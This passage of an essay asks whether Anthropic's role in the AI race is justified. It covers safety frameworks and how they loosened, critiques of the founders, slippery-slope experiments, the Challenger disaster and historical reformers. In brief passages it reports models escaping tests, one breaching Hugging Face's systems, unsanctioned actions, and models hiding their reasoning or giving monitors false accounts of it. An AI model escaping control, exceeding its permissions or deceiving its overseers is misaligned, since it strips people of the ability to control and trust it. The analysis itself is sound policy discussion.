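The best evidence of Anthropic's influence is the spread of safety frameworks, documents like the RSP that set out how a company will manage severe risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, and that some companies later added filters against bioweapons requests that resembled its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reported that twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025.

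Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for companies' safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, before any company had tried it. Governments also pushed for it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Six of those twenty had published nothing when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Mistral in France and Zhipu and Minimax in China. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

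The twelve published frameworks also differ in what they promise.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

This is roughly what Karnofsky would expect, since he thinks rivals copy the measures that require little sacrifice. Every company promises safeguards, but a third of them don't say when they would stop developing a model. Even the eight that do may have imitated Anthropic only to a limited extent, because a promise to stop requires no sacrifice until the company has to keep it.

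### Whether the promises lasted

OpenAI loosened its framework before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, from April 2025, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI emphasized in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the same update brought "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks, which can be true even though the update also added an exception.

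Anthropic had a similar exception. GovAI notes that the 2023 RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. The exception was much broader in the second version, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to October 2024. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's exception followed six months later. There is no evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic's, but a company that influences its rivals can lead them to adopt its loopholes as well as its safeguards.

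When Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding anything like Anthropic's new risk reports. There is little evidence yet on whether they will. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and it published a second document to meet Californian and European rules. By August it was rewriting the framework. One of its models had breached Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI had concluded that another, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could make the rules stricter or make them easier for OpenAI to meet.

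Anthropic did add one promise that could help good practices spread. It will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and cost about the same. GovAI would like other companies to promise the same. If they did, safeguards could spread even when job candidates and journalists never heard of them.

California's SB 53 grew partly out of voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's, so Anthropic has probably had some influence. But the law would remain in force if the company closed, so that past influence doesn't justify staying in the race. To justify staying, Anthropic has to expect to have more.

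### Whether Anthropic's founders sped up the field

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies who has worked with the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that Anthropic's founders sped up AI enormously, mostly before they started the company. He relies heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. By Hao's account, he took up language models partly for safety, because he wanted a system that people could talk to about human values. He then argued that OpenAI should make its models bigger as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have a lead it could use to work on safety. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot, while some of his colleagues wanted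 to scale up more gradually. In January 2020 he and several other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how predictably models improve with more data, computing power and size. Ellen asks why anyone who wanted a lead would publish that.

Amodei's team expected another company to do the same soon if OpenAI didn't. Ellen thinks the record contradicts this. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, but its leaders rejected a proposal to pool resources for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders weren't interested either, and Chinese companies began spending heavily only after ChatGPT. Hao concludes that no other company was ready to put so much money into scaling. Ellen guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI.

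Ellen's case against Anthropic itself is weaker. In 2023 the company told investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It also released several features before OpenAI did, including a model that could operate a web browser, in October 2024. But he grants that none of these features was a major advance on what already existed, and that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI.

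He also says that his analysis isn't balanced. Others at OpenAI pushed for scaling too, including Ilya Sutskever, who officially directed it. One Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's facts were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but did not go through the errors. Tallinn's point that the founders would have found other investors is a good defence of his own decision to invest, but it doesn't do much to defend the founders, because their skills were harder to replace than his money.

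Paul Christiano, who also worked on AI safety at OpenAI, has a more interesting reply. He thinks slower progress would have created a "hardware overhang", a growing stock of chips that nobody was yet using for large models. Once somebody saw what those chips could do, AI would have improved very suddenly, leaving less time to adapt. On this view, the early acceleration may have done little harm or even some good, and *a* could be negative for those years. Ellen answers that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more. This does weaken Christiano's argument, since chip production grew quickly once AI companies wanted so many, but neither side has measured which effect was larger.

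If Hao is right, some of the people who now say that powerful AI is inevitable said something similar in 2019, when almost nobody else was trying to build it. They may be right today, because several rich companies are now in the race and one could leave without stopping the rest. But their earlier claim is a good reason not to take the founders' word for how replaceable they are.

### Models that companies held back

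Cases where a company held back a model are the closest thing to an experiment on whether restraint slows the field. After announcing GPT-2, OpenAI withheld the full code for about nine months, but researchers elsewhere could build similar models from its published descriptions. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI set off the AI boom anyway when it released ChatGPT that November.

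Karnofsky could cite this as proof that one company's restraint achieves little, since it delayed the boom by months at most. Ellen could reply that it shows how few companies were involved. If OpenAI had also waited, there might have been no boom for some time. Both readings of this single case are reasonable.

Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 is another small test. If rivals hurry to take advantage of the gap, that would support Karnofsky, and if they slow down too, that would support Coxon. But in either case, they might have changed their schedules for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

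### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be rivals' internal records, such as emails and board papers. These could show whether OpenAI or Google launched something earlier or bought more chips because of Anthropic, or adopted a safeguard because job candidates kept asking for it. They could also confirm claims like Coxon's that OpenAI dropped Sora because of competition from Anthropic. Companies rarely publish such records, though some become public through lawsuits. An outside body could also run the same tests on every company's strongest unreleased models, which would give some idea of how much safer a careful company's systems are.

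Other parts of the question would remain unanswerable. Nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic never existed. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or made it faster. The risks in the formula are also probabilities of an event that would happen at most once, so nobody can calculate them from past cases, and if a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to correct the estimate. If the world comes through safely, people will still disagree about whether Anthropic helped or was just lucky. Tallinn accepts that he can't be sure the safety work he has paid for made up for the AI development he helped to fund.

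Companies could at least publish their forecasts of what rivals will do. Anthropic, for example, could do this before delaying a model or speeding one up. After a few years, outsiders would know how often the company had been right that others would go ahead anyway.

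## Do compromises accumulate?

A company that is careful today may be careless by the time it builds a system that could cause a catastrophe. Its case for staying in the race depends on that care, so the case would then fail even if the company had been right about its rivals. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic's care may not last. Coxon had seen no compromise on safety when he left, but he expected the pressure to lead to some. Machiavelli similarly doubted that a man who takes power by bad means would use it well.

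Compromises accumulate if one makes the next more likely or larger. A long list of compromises doesn't prove this, because a company could weaken ten rules for good, unrelated reasons.

### How one compromise leads to the next

People usually judge a proposed change against the current rule rather than the original one, so each compromise becomes the baseline for the next. If a company makes seven decisions that each keep 90% of the previous standard, it ends up with about 48% of the original.

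| Decision | Standard before | Standard after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 3 | 81 | 72.9 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 59.0 | 53.1 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 | 47.8 | 5.3 |

If each decision keeps 90% of the previous standard, about 48% of the original (0.9⁷) remains after the seventh. The managers could truthfully call that decision their smallest change yet, although it takes the company below half of its original standard. Smaller steps would only delay this, to the fourteenth decision if each kept 95%.

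Real safety standards aren't measured in percentages, and the example assumes that every decision lowers the standard. If the company had instead raised its standard by 10% in three of the seven decisions, it would still have about 87% of its original standard.

A company's financial commitments can make stopping more expensive each year. To stay at the frontier, it raises money from investors who expect growth, signs long contracts for computing power, and pays its staff partly in shares. If it spends $20 million a month on computing at first and $2 billion a month a few years later, the computing wasted by a three-month pause rises from $60 million to $6 billion. Managers who would have accepted the first loss might refuse the second, even if they cared about safety as much as ever. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast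 while assuring governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A company can also change without anyone in it changing their mind. Imagine that 40 of its 100 employees would object to weakening a safety rule. After each such decision, a quarter of the objectors resign, and the company replaces them with people who knew the new rule when they applied. After three decisions, only about 17 objectors remain, so the fourth will meet much less resistance than the first.

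Something like this has happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left it, and so did Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026. The team was supposed to ensure that OpenAI's most advanced AI benefited everyone. But people who leave one company may strengthen another, so such departures can make one company less careful without making the whole industry less careful.

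There is also evidence against the filter. The Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks said of concern about AI's dangers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). If worried people simply left, senior staff should be the least worried. However, those who stay may have learned to live with their worry and no longer oppose the company's decisions.

Compromises also spread between rivals. If two companies each promise to keep a safeguard unless the other drops it, either can free both from the promise by dropping it. Restoring the safeguard is harder, because neither wants to go first. When Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026, it said it would delay a dangerous model as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). In a close race nobody has a significant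 lead, so if every company adopted this rule, none would have to delay.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that the companies have themselves to blame for the race. He thinks it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He is probably right that a law would have been harder to loosen, since a company can't repeal one by itself.

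Finally, people describe their compromises in neutral words. The psychologist Albert Bandura called the ways people stop judging themselves "moral disengagement". Examples include spreading responsibility around and redescribing a harmful act as harmless. An employee who would refuse to help break a promise may be happy to help when the same act is called updating a framework. The neutral words are sometimes accurate, because companies do have to update their frameworks, but they become a problem when nobody inside the company can use the blunter ones any longer.

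### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested parts of the idea that compromises accumulate, often in experiments with jars of pennies. In the best-known one, reported in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people approved or rejected estimates of the money in a jar. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved, so they gained by accepting inflated ones, but a random check of one round in ten could cost them $5. The jars held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the eleventh round. For the others, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14.

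From then on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The people who had seen a gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the others approved 24%. The difference, about 0.86 standard deviations, is large for psychology. In a second study, with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%. The test statistic for that result matches 200 observations, but 74 people judging two rounds each make only 148. Correcting the count weakens the result but doesn't remove it.

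This experiment should no longer be cited as proof that nobody notices gradual wrongdoing, though it still is. In February 2025 Max Bazerman, who wrote the paper with Francesca Gino, reported on the Many Co-Authors page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* that he had taken part in a failed direct replication of one of its studies. He no longer stands by the paper. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data.

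Harvard investigated Gino over other work and concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in *The Atlantic*. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies wrongdoing. The 2009 paper wasn't among the four, so its result may be wrong without being fraudulent.

David Welsh and colleagues (2015) had participants solve problems for money over three rounds, with the chance to lie about how many they had solved. When the reward per problem rose in stages, 50% cheated for 25 cents in the first round and 60% for $2.50 in the last, according to results quoted by Big Think. Among people who could not cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30% cheated for $2.50. The gap is big, but the first group had also had two rounds to learn that nobody caught them. In another of Welsh's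 experiments, people cheated less if they first thought about risks and bad outcomes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*.

Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues (2016) had 55 participants advise a partner, over 60 rounds, on how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some versions participants earned more by misleading the partner, and in those versions their lies grew. The average lie correlated with the round number at 0.66 when lying hurt the partner and 0.83 when it helped them both, though averaging across participants makes the trend look smoother than it was for any one of them. The lies didn't grow when lying cost the participant money and helped only the partner.

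A compromise that helps the company, and that its leaders believe also helps the world, resembles the version in which both partners gained. The lies in that version were also larger on average. So believing that a deception helps others may be no protection if the deceiver profits too.

Garrett's team also scanned 25 of the participants and found that the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, responded less to lying as they kept lying. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, said in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that somebody needed to repeat this with more people.

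Later experiments suggest that whether lying keeps growing depends on how people are paid. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, had 76 students report dice rolls over 20 rounds, with higher numbers earning more. Lying kept rising if the researchers paid for one random round, as in Garrett's experiment, but rose and then fell if they paid for every round. In further studies, it kept rising even with payment for every round if the students were unhappy with their pay. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* also describes a slight fall in lying over time when all correct rounds counted towards pay. Perhaps people stop once they feel they have enough, and a company in a race might never reach that point.

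*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, by Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017), reports the opposite of a slippery slope. In four experiments, people were more likely to commit severe corruption if they got the chance immediately than if they had started with minor corruption. The team had wondered whether people might give in to a single "golden opportunity", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. A company could likewise keep its small promises for years and then suddenly break a large one.

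Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, looked for a point at which people stop deciding whether to cheat and do it every time. They asked 36 students which side of a box held more dots, and paid ten times as much for answering "right" as for answering "left", whichever was correct. By the end, 19 of the 36 always gave the better-paid answer. Once they had started doing so, their response time on rounds where the truth paid less fell from about 0.7 seconds to 0.4. They seem to have stopped thinking about the choice, though they may just have worked out that nobody would object.

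Dan Ariely, who co-wrote Garrett's paper, also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty with Gino, Bazerman and two others, which the journal later retracted. The entry for that paper in FORRT's replication database, *RETRACTED: Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, lists one replication attempt, which failed. The retraction does not concern Garrett's experiments, but a field with this history needs independent replications more than most fields do.

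The remaining evidence supports only a modest claim, that some people lie more over time, at least when they profit and don't feel they have earned enough. The claim that observers miss gradual wrongdoing has lost its main support. None of these experiments involved managers who argue for months over a written policy while journalists watch. But the other mechanisms don't depend on these psychological effects. A company's contracts and staff turnover could lower its standards even if every individual in it stayed as honest as before.

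### The *Challenger* launches

The best account of standards slipping in a real organization is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. After years of studying documents and interviews, she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules.

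The engineers had originally expected no damage to the O-rings at all. When they found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they began a cycle that went on for years:

1. Engineers found damage that the design said should not occur.
2. They reported it as a possible danger and investigated.
3. Their tests and calculations suggested that the joint would still hold, with some margin.
4. Engineers and managers formally accepted the risk, and NASA launched again.
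5. The shuttle came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and they judged the next damage against the new limit.

Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The night before the last launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and the engineers' bosses overruled them. The objection sounded weak partly because the same engineers had spent years explaining why damaged O-rings were acceptable. Anyone at an AI company who has approved six small exceptions will have the same trouble objecting to a seventh.

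Vaughan chose her case because it ended in disaster. Organizations routinely accept small departures from their rules, usually without harm, and few books are written about those cases. But NASA provided a second example in 2003, when a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* at launch and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

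NASA's mistake is hard to distinguish from learning, because its engineers were collecting evidence and revising their views. But they wrongly treated each safe shuttle return as proof that they understood the booster joint. Similarly, an AI company that releases ten models without a catastrophe has learned little about whether its safeguards would hold against a much more capable model.

AI companies faced a problem like NASA's O-ring damage in 2026, when models began escaping from tests. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta reported escapes, and the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. That was sensible, but NASA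 also investigated its O-ring damage and made repairs. The escapes could still become normalized later, if the companies began comparing each one with the previous one and stopped asking why models escape at all.

### Whether only profit-seekers can stay

Some critics think character is irrelevant because only companies that put profit first can stay at the frontier. They argue that building the best models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which only large technology companies and big investors can pay for. These funders want a return, so they will hesitate to spend billions on a model that its developer might withhold for the good of humanity, especially if a less scrupulous developer would take the same money. The critics conclude that a company that often puts safety ahead of revenue will get less computing power and fall behind.

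Compromises would accumulate at the frontier even if every founder kept their principles, because the strictest founders would no longer be there.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best evidence for this view. The nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying it could not trust him to be candid. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board took him back within five days. Many of those employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry with a board that explained itself badly. Still, the board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not make his removal last, because the staff and computing power could go elsewhere.

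The argument is overstated. Profit and safety often require the same things, since customers want a model that does what they ask and doesn't leak their data. Restraint can also attract customers. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused the Pentagon's demands. Investors also knew about Anthropic's unusual governance when they put their money in.

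A company can therefore show some restraint, but probably not so much that it loses its place in the race. The Pentagon contract was small compared with the capital that Amodei saw in the Gulf. Anthropic's refusal still counts against the critics, because it exposed the company to much wider damage than the loss of the contract. To refute them outright, a company would have to give up a large share of its revenue for years and still build models as good as anyone's. If no company ever does, a safety-motivated company will be careful only until care becomes very expensive, and preventing a catastrophe may well require more care than that.

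Laws could change this, because a rule that burdens every company equally doesn't give the least careful one an advantage. The argument is therefore a better reason to want regulation than to despise the people who work at AI companies.

### Accumulation, learning or changed circumstances

Most of the best-known rule changes at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic loosened a limit. Accumulating compromises would explain this, but so would two more innocent possibilities. The companies may have learned that their early rules were badly designed, or the world may have changed so much that rules written in 2018 or 2023 no longer made sense. The record should look somewhat different under each explanation.

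| Explanation | Direction of the changes | When they come | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Mostly looser | Just before a limit would cost something | The looser rule becomes the new starting point |
| Honest learning | Looser and stricter | After new evidence about dangers or safeguards | The company can say what it learned |
| Changed circumstances | Depends on events | After a rival, a government or the market does something new | The old rule returns if the old circumstances do |

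Learning explains some of Anthropic's changes well. A company that has just missed a testing deadline knows more about how long testing takes than it did when it set the deadline. The narrowing of its security standard looks worse, because the rule changed just as it was about to become a burden. But companies also tend to discover a rule's faults when they first have to apply it, so the timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was learning or compromising.

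Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is harder to explain by changed circumstances, because the situation the company feared had not yet arisen. It had learned that the old policy gave it an incentive not to notice when a model became dangerous. That is a good reason to have someone else assess the danger, but a weaker reason to drop the pause.

At OpenAI, the effects of changed circumstances are hard to separate from those of accumulated compromises. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns because it needed more money than capped investors would provide. It needed the money because it had chosen to compete at enormous scale, which the for-profit arm it created in 2019 had made possible. Each step was a reasonable response to circumstances, many of which earlier steps had created.

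Google fits the pattern of gradual compromise least. It kept its pledge on weapons for more than six years and then deleted it all at once, which looks more like Köbis's "golden opportunity" than a slippery slope. So does Anthropic's change of February 2026, which was large, public and easy to notice.

This list of changes is also biased, because critics track broken promises while stricter rules get less attention. The companies did add some stricter rules, such as Anthropic's regular risk reports. But none of the best-known limits they dropped has so far returned in its old form, and new reports are a poor substitute for a promise to stop. On balance, the record supports the view that compromises accumulate at OpenAI and, more weakly, at Anthropic. It is stronger evidence of pressure from money and rivals than of people becoming less troubled by compromise.

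### Models the companies held back

Compromises don't always lead to larger ones. If they did, OpenAI should have been the last company to slow down in 2026, but it slowed down before Anthropic. In August it slowed the release of Astra because of the model's cybersecurity risks, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. Anthropic said that week that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

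The delay was short. Axios reported that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical threshold and was preparing to release it broadly anyway, at first limiting its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI's 2023 rule capped the risk remaining after safeguards at medium, so the company can argue that restricting the dangerous abilities kept to the rule's spirit. Even so, few people who read the 2023 rule would have expected OpenAI to broadly release a model rated critical.

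Anthropic also had a stronger model, Model 2, that it was not planning to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company trains many exploratory versions it never means to sell. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data. Withholding such a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does little to slow the race, since the company can use the model to build the next one.

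In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

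Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to a recent delay in pre-training and said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

Her sources were anonymous, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. But if the report is roughly right, plenty of people who object have stayed, so there is still dissent at both companies despite the departures. It also suggests that the people who make decisions and the people who run the tests may be using different standards, as Vaughan's engineers and managers had come to do by the night before the launch.

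The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would be partly a form of restraint, but Anthropic's original promise to pause covered development as well as release. If companies come to treat a model too dangerous to sell as fit to run their own research, they will have moved the baseline again while appearing to have kept to it. Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

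### What record would settle it

Someone could test whether compromises accumulate by listing every safety commitment a company has made, with the original wording, the date of each change, the company's stated reason, and whether the commitment was about to constrain it. Accumulation would be the best explanation if most of the changes loosened a rule shortly before it would have constrained the company, and if the rule stayed loose after the stated reason no longer applied. The case would be stronger still if each change made a later one necessary, for example by bringing in money on terms that a pause would break.

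If a company tightened its rules as often as it loosened them, and the stricter rules held it back as much as the looser ones helped it, that would be evidence that compromises don't accumulate. Restoring a limit it had dropped would be strong evidence. The best single piece of evidence would be a company applying its first published policy to its newest model and stopping where that policy required. Anthropic could publish this comparison without stopping, by stating what its 2023 policy would have required of each model it has trained since.

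A company could show that it is learning by writing down in advance what evidence would make it loosen or tighten a rule. An outside body could also survey staff anonymously every year and keep surveying those who leave. If concern fell among current staff but stayed high among those who had left, departures would be the likely cause. If the same people became less concerned while the models grew more dangerous, that would suggest normalization, unless they could point to improved safeguards.

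Even a complete list of changes would be short, and a short list can show a pattern that arose by chance. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten a rule, the probability that all of seven changes loosened one would be less than 1%, but the probability that at least five did would be about 23%.

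## Reformers who took power by bad means: did they give it back?

Accumulated compromises would matter much less if companies later undid them. A company might loosen its rules to stay in the race, then restore them once it had a safe lead or a law had slowed every company down. Anyone who defends a compromise as temporary is predicting this kind of reversion, a return to a principle once the reason for setting it aside has passed. The AI companies are too young to provide much evidence of whether it happens. Rulers and political parties have a far longer record of setting principles aside in an emergency, though the cases people remember are not a representative sample.

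### Machiavelli's puzzle

Machiavelli thought reformers who took power by bad means would rarely give it back. In the *Discourses* chapter *How a free government existing in a corrupt city may be preserved* (Standard Ebooks edition), he asks how anyone could rescue free government in a city whose citizens have become corrupt. A reformer could change its institutions gradually, but he would have to notice the trouble while it was still remote and then persuade people to give up their habits because of an evil they knew only "by conjecture". If he waited until everyone saw the problem, ordinary methods would be too weak, and he would have to take over the city by force.

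Machiavelli argues that the same man will seldom both seize a city and restore its freedom, because seizing it takes a bad man and restoring it takes a good one. A good man will seldom be willing to become prince "by evil ways", and a bad man who has done so will seldom "think of turning to good account his ill-acquired authority".

Walzer's candidate, a good man who makes the bad deal anyway, would be an exception. Machiavelli allows for a few such exceptions. Cleomenes of Sparta killed the ephors, the magistrates who checked the kings, and Romulus killed his brother and his fellow ruler Titus Tatius, yet both used their power well. Machiavelli thinks they managed this only because their people were not yet very corrupt. Romulus is a legend, so better-documented cases are a fairer test.

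### Rome's dictators

The Roman Republic normally divided supreme power between two consuls, who served for a year. In a crisis, a consul could name a dictator to deal with one problem, usually a war. The dictator had to resign when he finished the job, or after six months at the latest. The Senate kept some oversight, and at least some dictators could be prosecuted after they left office. For about three centuries, dictators almost always left on time, and many left early. Machiavelli gave much of the credit to the short term and the limited task.

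The dictatorship had been out of use for more than a century when the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after winning a civil war. A new law made him dictator with no time limit so that he could rewrite the constitution. The law also approved what he had already done, including publishing lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. Sulla strengthened the Senate and took most of their power from the tribunes, who represented ordinary citizens.

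Nobody could have forced Sulla out, but he resigned the dictatorship within about three years and died a private citizen in 78 BC. He had finished the reforms he wanted, and retirement was unusually safe for him because most of his enemies were dead and he had settled tens of thousands of loyal veterans on confiscated land.

Sulla resigned the dictatorship, but he could not undo the example he had set. In 70 BC, two of his former commanders, Pompey and Crassus, undid a central part of his constitution by restoring the tribunes' powers. Julius Caesar, who made himself dictator for life in 44 BC, supposedly joked that Sulla had not known his ABC when he resigned. A group of senators murdered Caesar a few weeks after he took the title.

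### Cromwell and his parliaments

Oliver Cromwell fought a civil war for Parliament against Charles I, who had ruled without it for eleven years. In April 1653, while the remaining members of the House of Commons were debating a bill for new elections, Cromwell brought in soldiers and expelled them, accusing them of clinging to power. The historian Blair Worden has argued that the bill would have replaced them, contrary to what the army said afterwards.

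Cromwell expected to hand power to a godlier assembly. He and his officers chose about 140 men for it, who met in July and gave power back to him in December. A written constitution then made him Lord Protector and required a new parliament at least every three years. He called two, kept critics out of both, and dissolved both after quarrels over how the country should be governed. He turned down the crown in 1657 but accepted the right to name his successor, and he died in office the next year.

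Cromwell may well have sincerely wanted a parliament, provided he could work with it. Only the army could have made him accept any other kind, and the army had a lot to lose from free elections, since the voters might bring back the monarchy. Cromwell also had a lot to lose, because he had signed the king's death warrant. After the monarchy returned in 1660, the new government executed several of the other men who had signed it, then dug up Cromwell's body and hanged it.

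### Lincoln and habeas corpus

Habeas corpus is a prisoner's right to have a court decide whether the government may hold him. The American constitution allows its suspension during a rebellion or invasion but does not say who may suspend it, though the clause appears in the article about Congress. In April 1861, Congress was out of session and rebel sympathizers were cutting the railway to Washington. Abraham Lincoln authorized the army to suspend habeas corpus along the line from Philadelphia to Washington.

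Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled in May that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, and Lincoln ignored him. In July Lincoln asked Congress whether "all the laws, but one" should go unenforced to avoid breaking that one. The next year he extended the suspension to the whole country for people accused of resisting the draft or helping the rebels. The historian Mark Neely counted at least 14,000 arrests of civilians during the war, though many were smugglers, draft evaders or residents of Confederate territory rather than political critics.

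People other than Lincoln mostly restored the right. In March 1863 Congress authorized him to suspend it, but only while the rebellion lasted, and required the government to give the courts lists of prisoners. Lincoln also faced the voters in 1864, and privately expected to lose. The surrender of the Confederate armies in the spring of 1865 removed the reason for the suspension, and President Andrew Johnson ended it in most of the North that December. In 1866 the Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try civilians where ordinary courts were open.

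Lincoln had been murdered by then, so nobody knows how readily he would have given up the power himself. The courts also achieved little for the prisoners during the war, when help would have mattered most.

### The German Social Democrats in 1914

The Social Democratic Party (SPD) was the largest party in the German parliament in 1914 and had more than a million members. With other European socialist parties, it had promised to oppose war. In a private meeting on 3 August, 78 of its deputies supported war credits, the loans that would pay for the fighting, and 14 opposed them. The minority then followed party discipline, and the deputies voted unanimously for the credits the next day.

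Many deputies believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia. They also feared that the government would crush the party if it refused, as Bismarck had tried to do with a law that banned its organizations from 1878 to 1890. The party declared that it opposed conquest and would demand peace once Germany was secure.

Members and voters could in principle have held the SPD to its promise to oppose the war, but Germany did not hold another general election until 1919. In 1917 the party backed a parliamentary resolution for peace without annexations, yet it went on voting for war credits. It had already forced out deputies who voted against the credits, and they founded a rival party. After Germany's defeat the SPD led a new republic in which women could vote, so it did not abandon all its principles. But it never acted on its promise when opposing the war could have shortened it.

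Three years before the vote, the sociologist Robert Michels, a former member, had explained in *Political Parties* (1911) why such a party might behave this way. He argued that a party needs an organization to win anything, and that a large organization needs full-time officials. These officials acquire skills that ordinary members lack, and they depend on the party for their living. They come to treat its survival as the goal and avoid any action that might get it destroyed. Michels thought every large organization ends up in the hands of a few people, which he called the "iron law of oligarchy".

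The 1914 vote fits his theory well, and he deserves credit for publishing the theory beforehand. But the French socialists, whose organization was much weaker, also supported the war. The two socialist deputies in Serbia's parliament voted against war credits even though Austria-Hungary had attacked their country. A big organization with a lot to lose may find it harder to keep its principles, but many other factors affect the decision.

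### States of emergency

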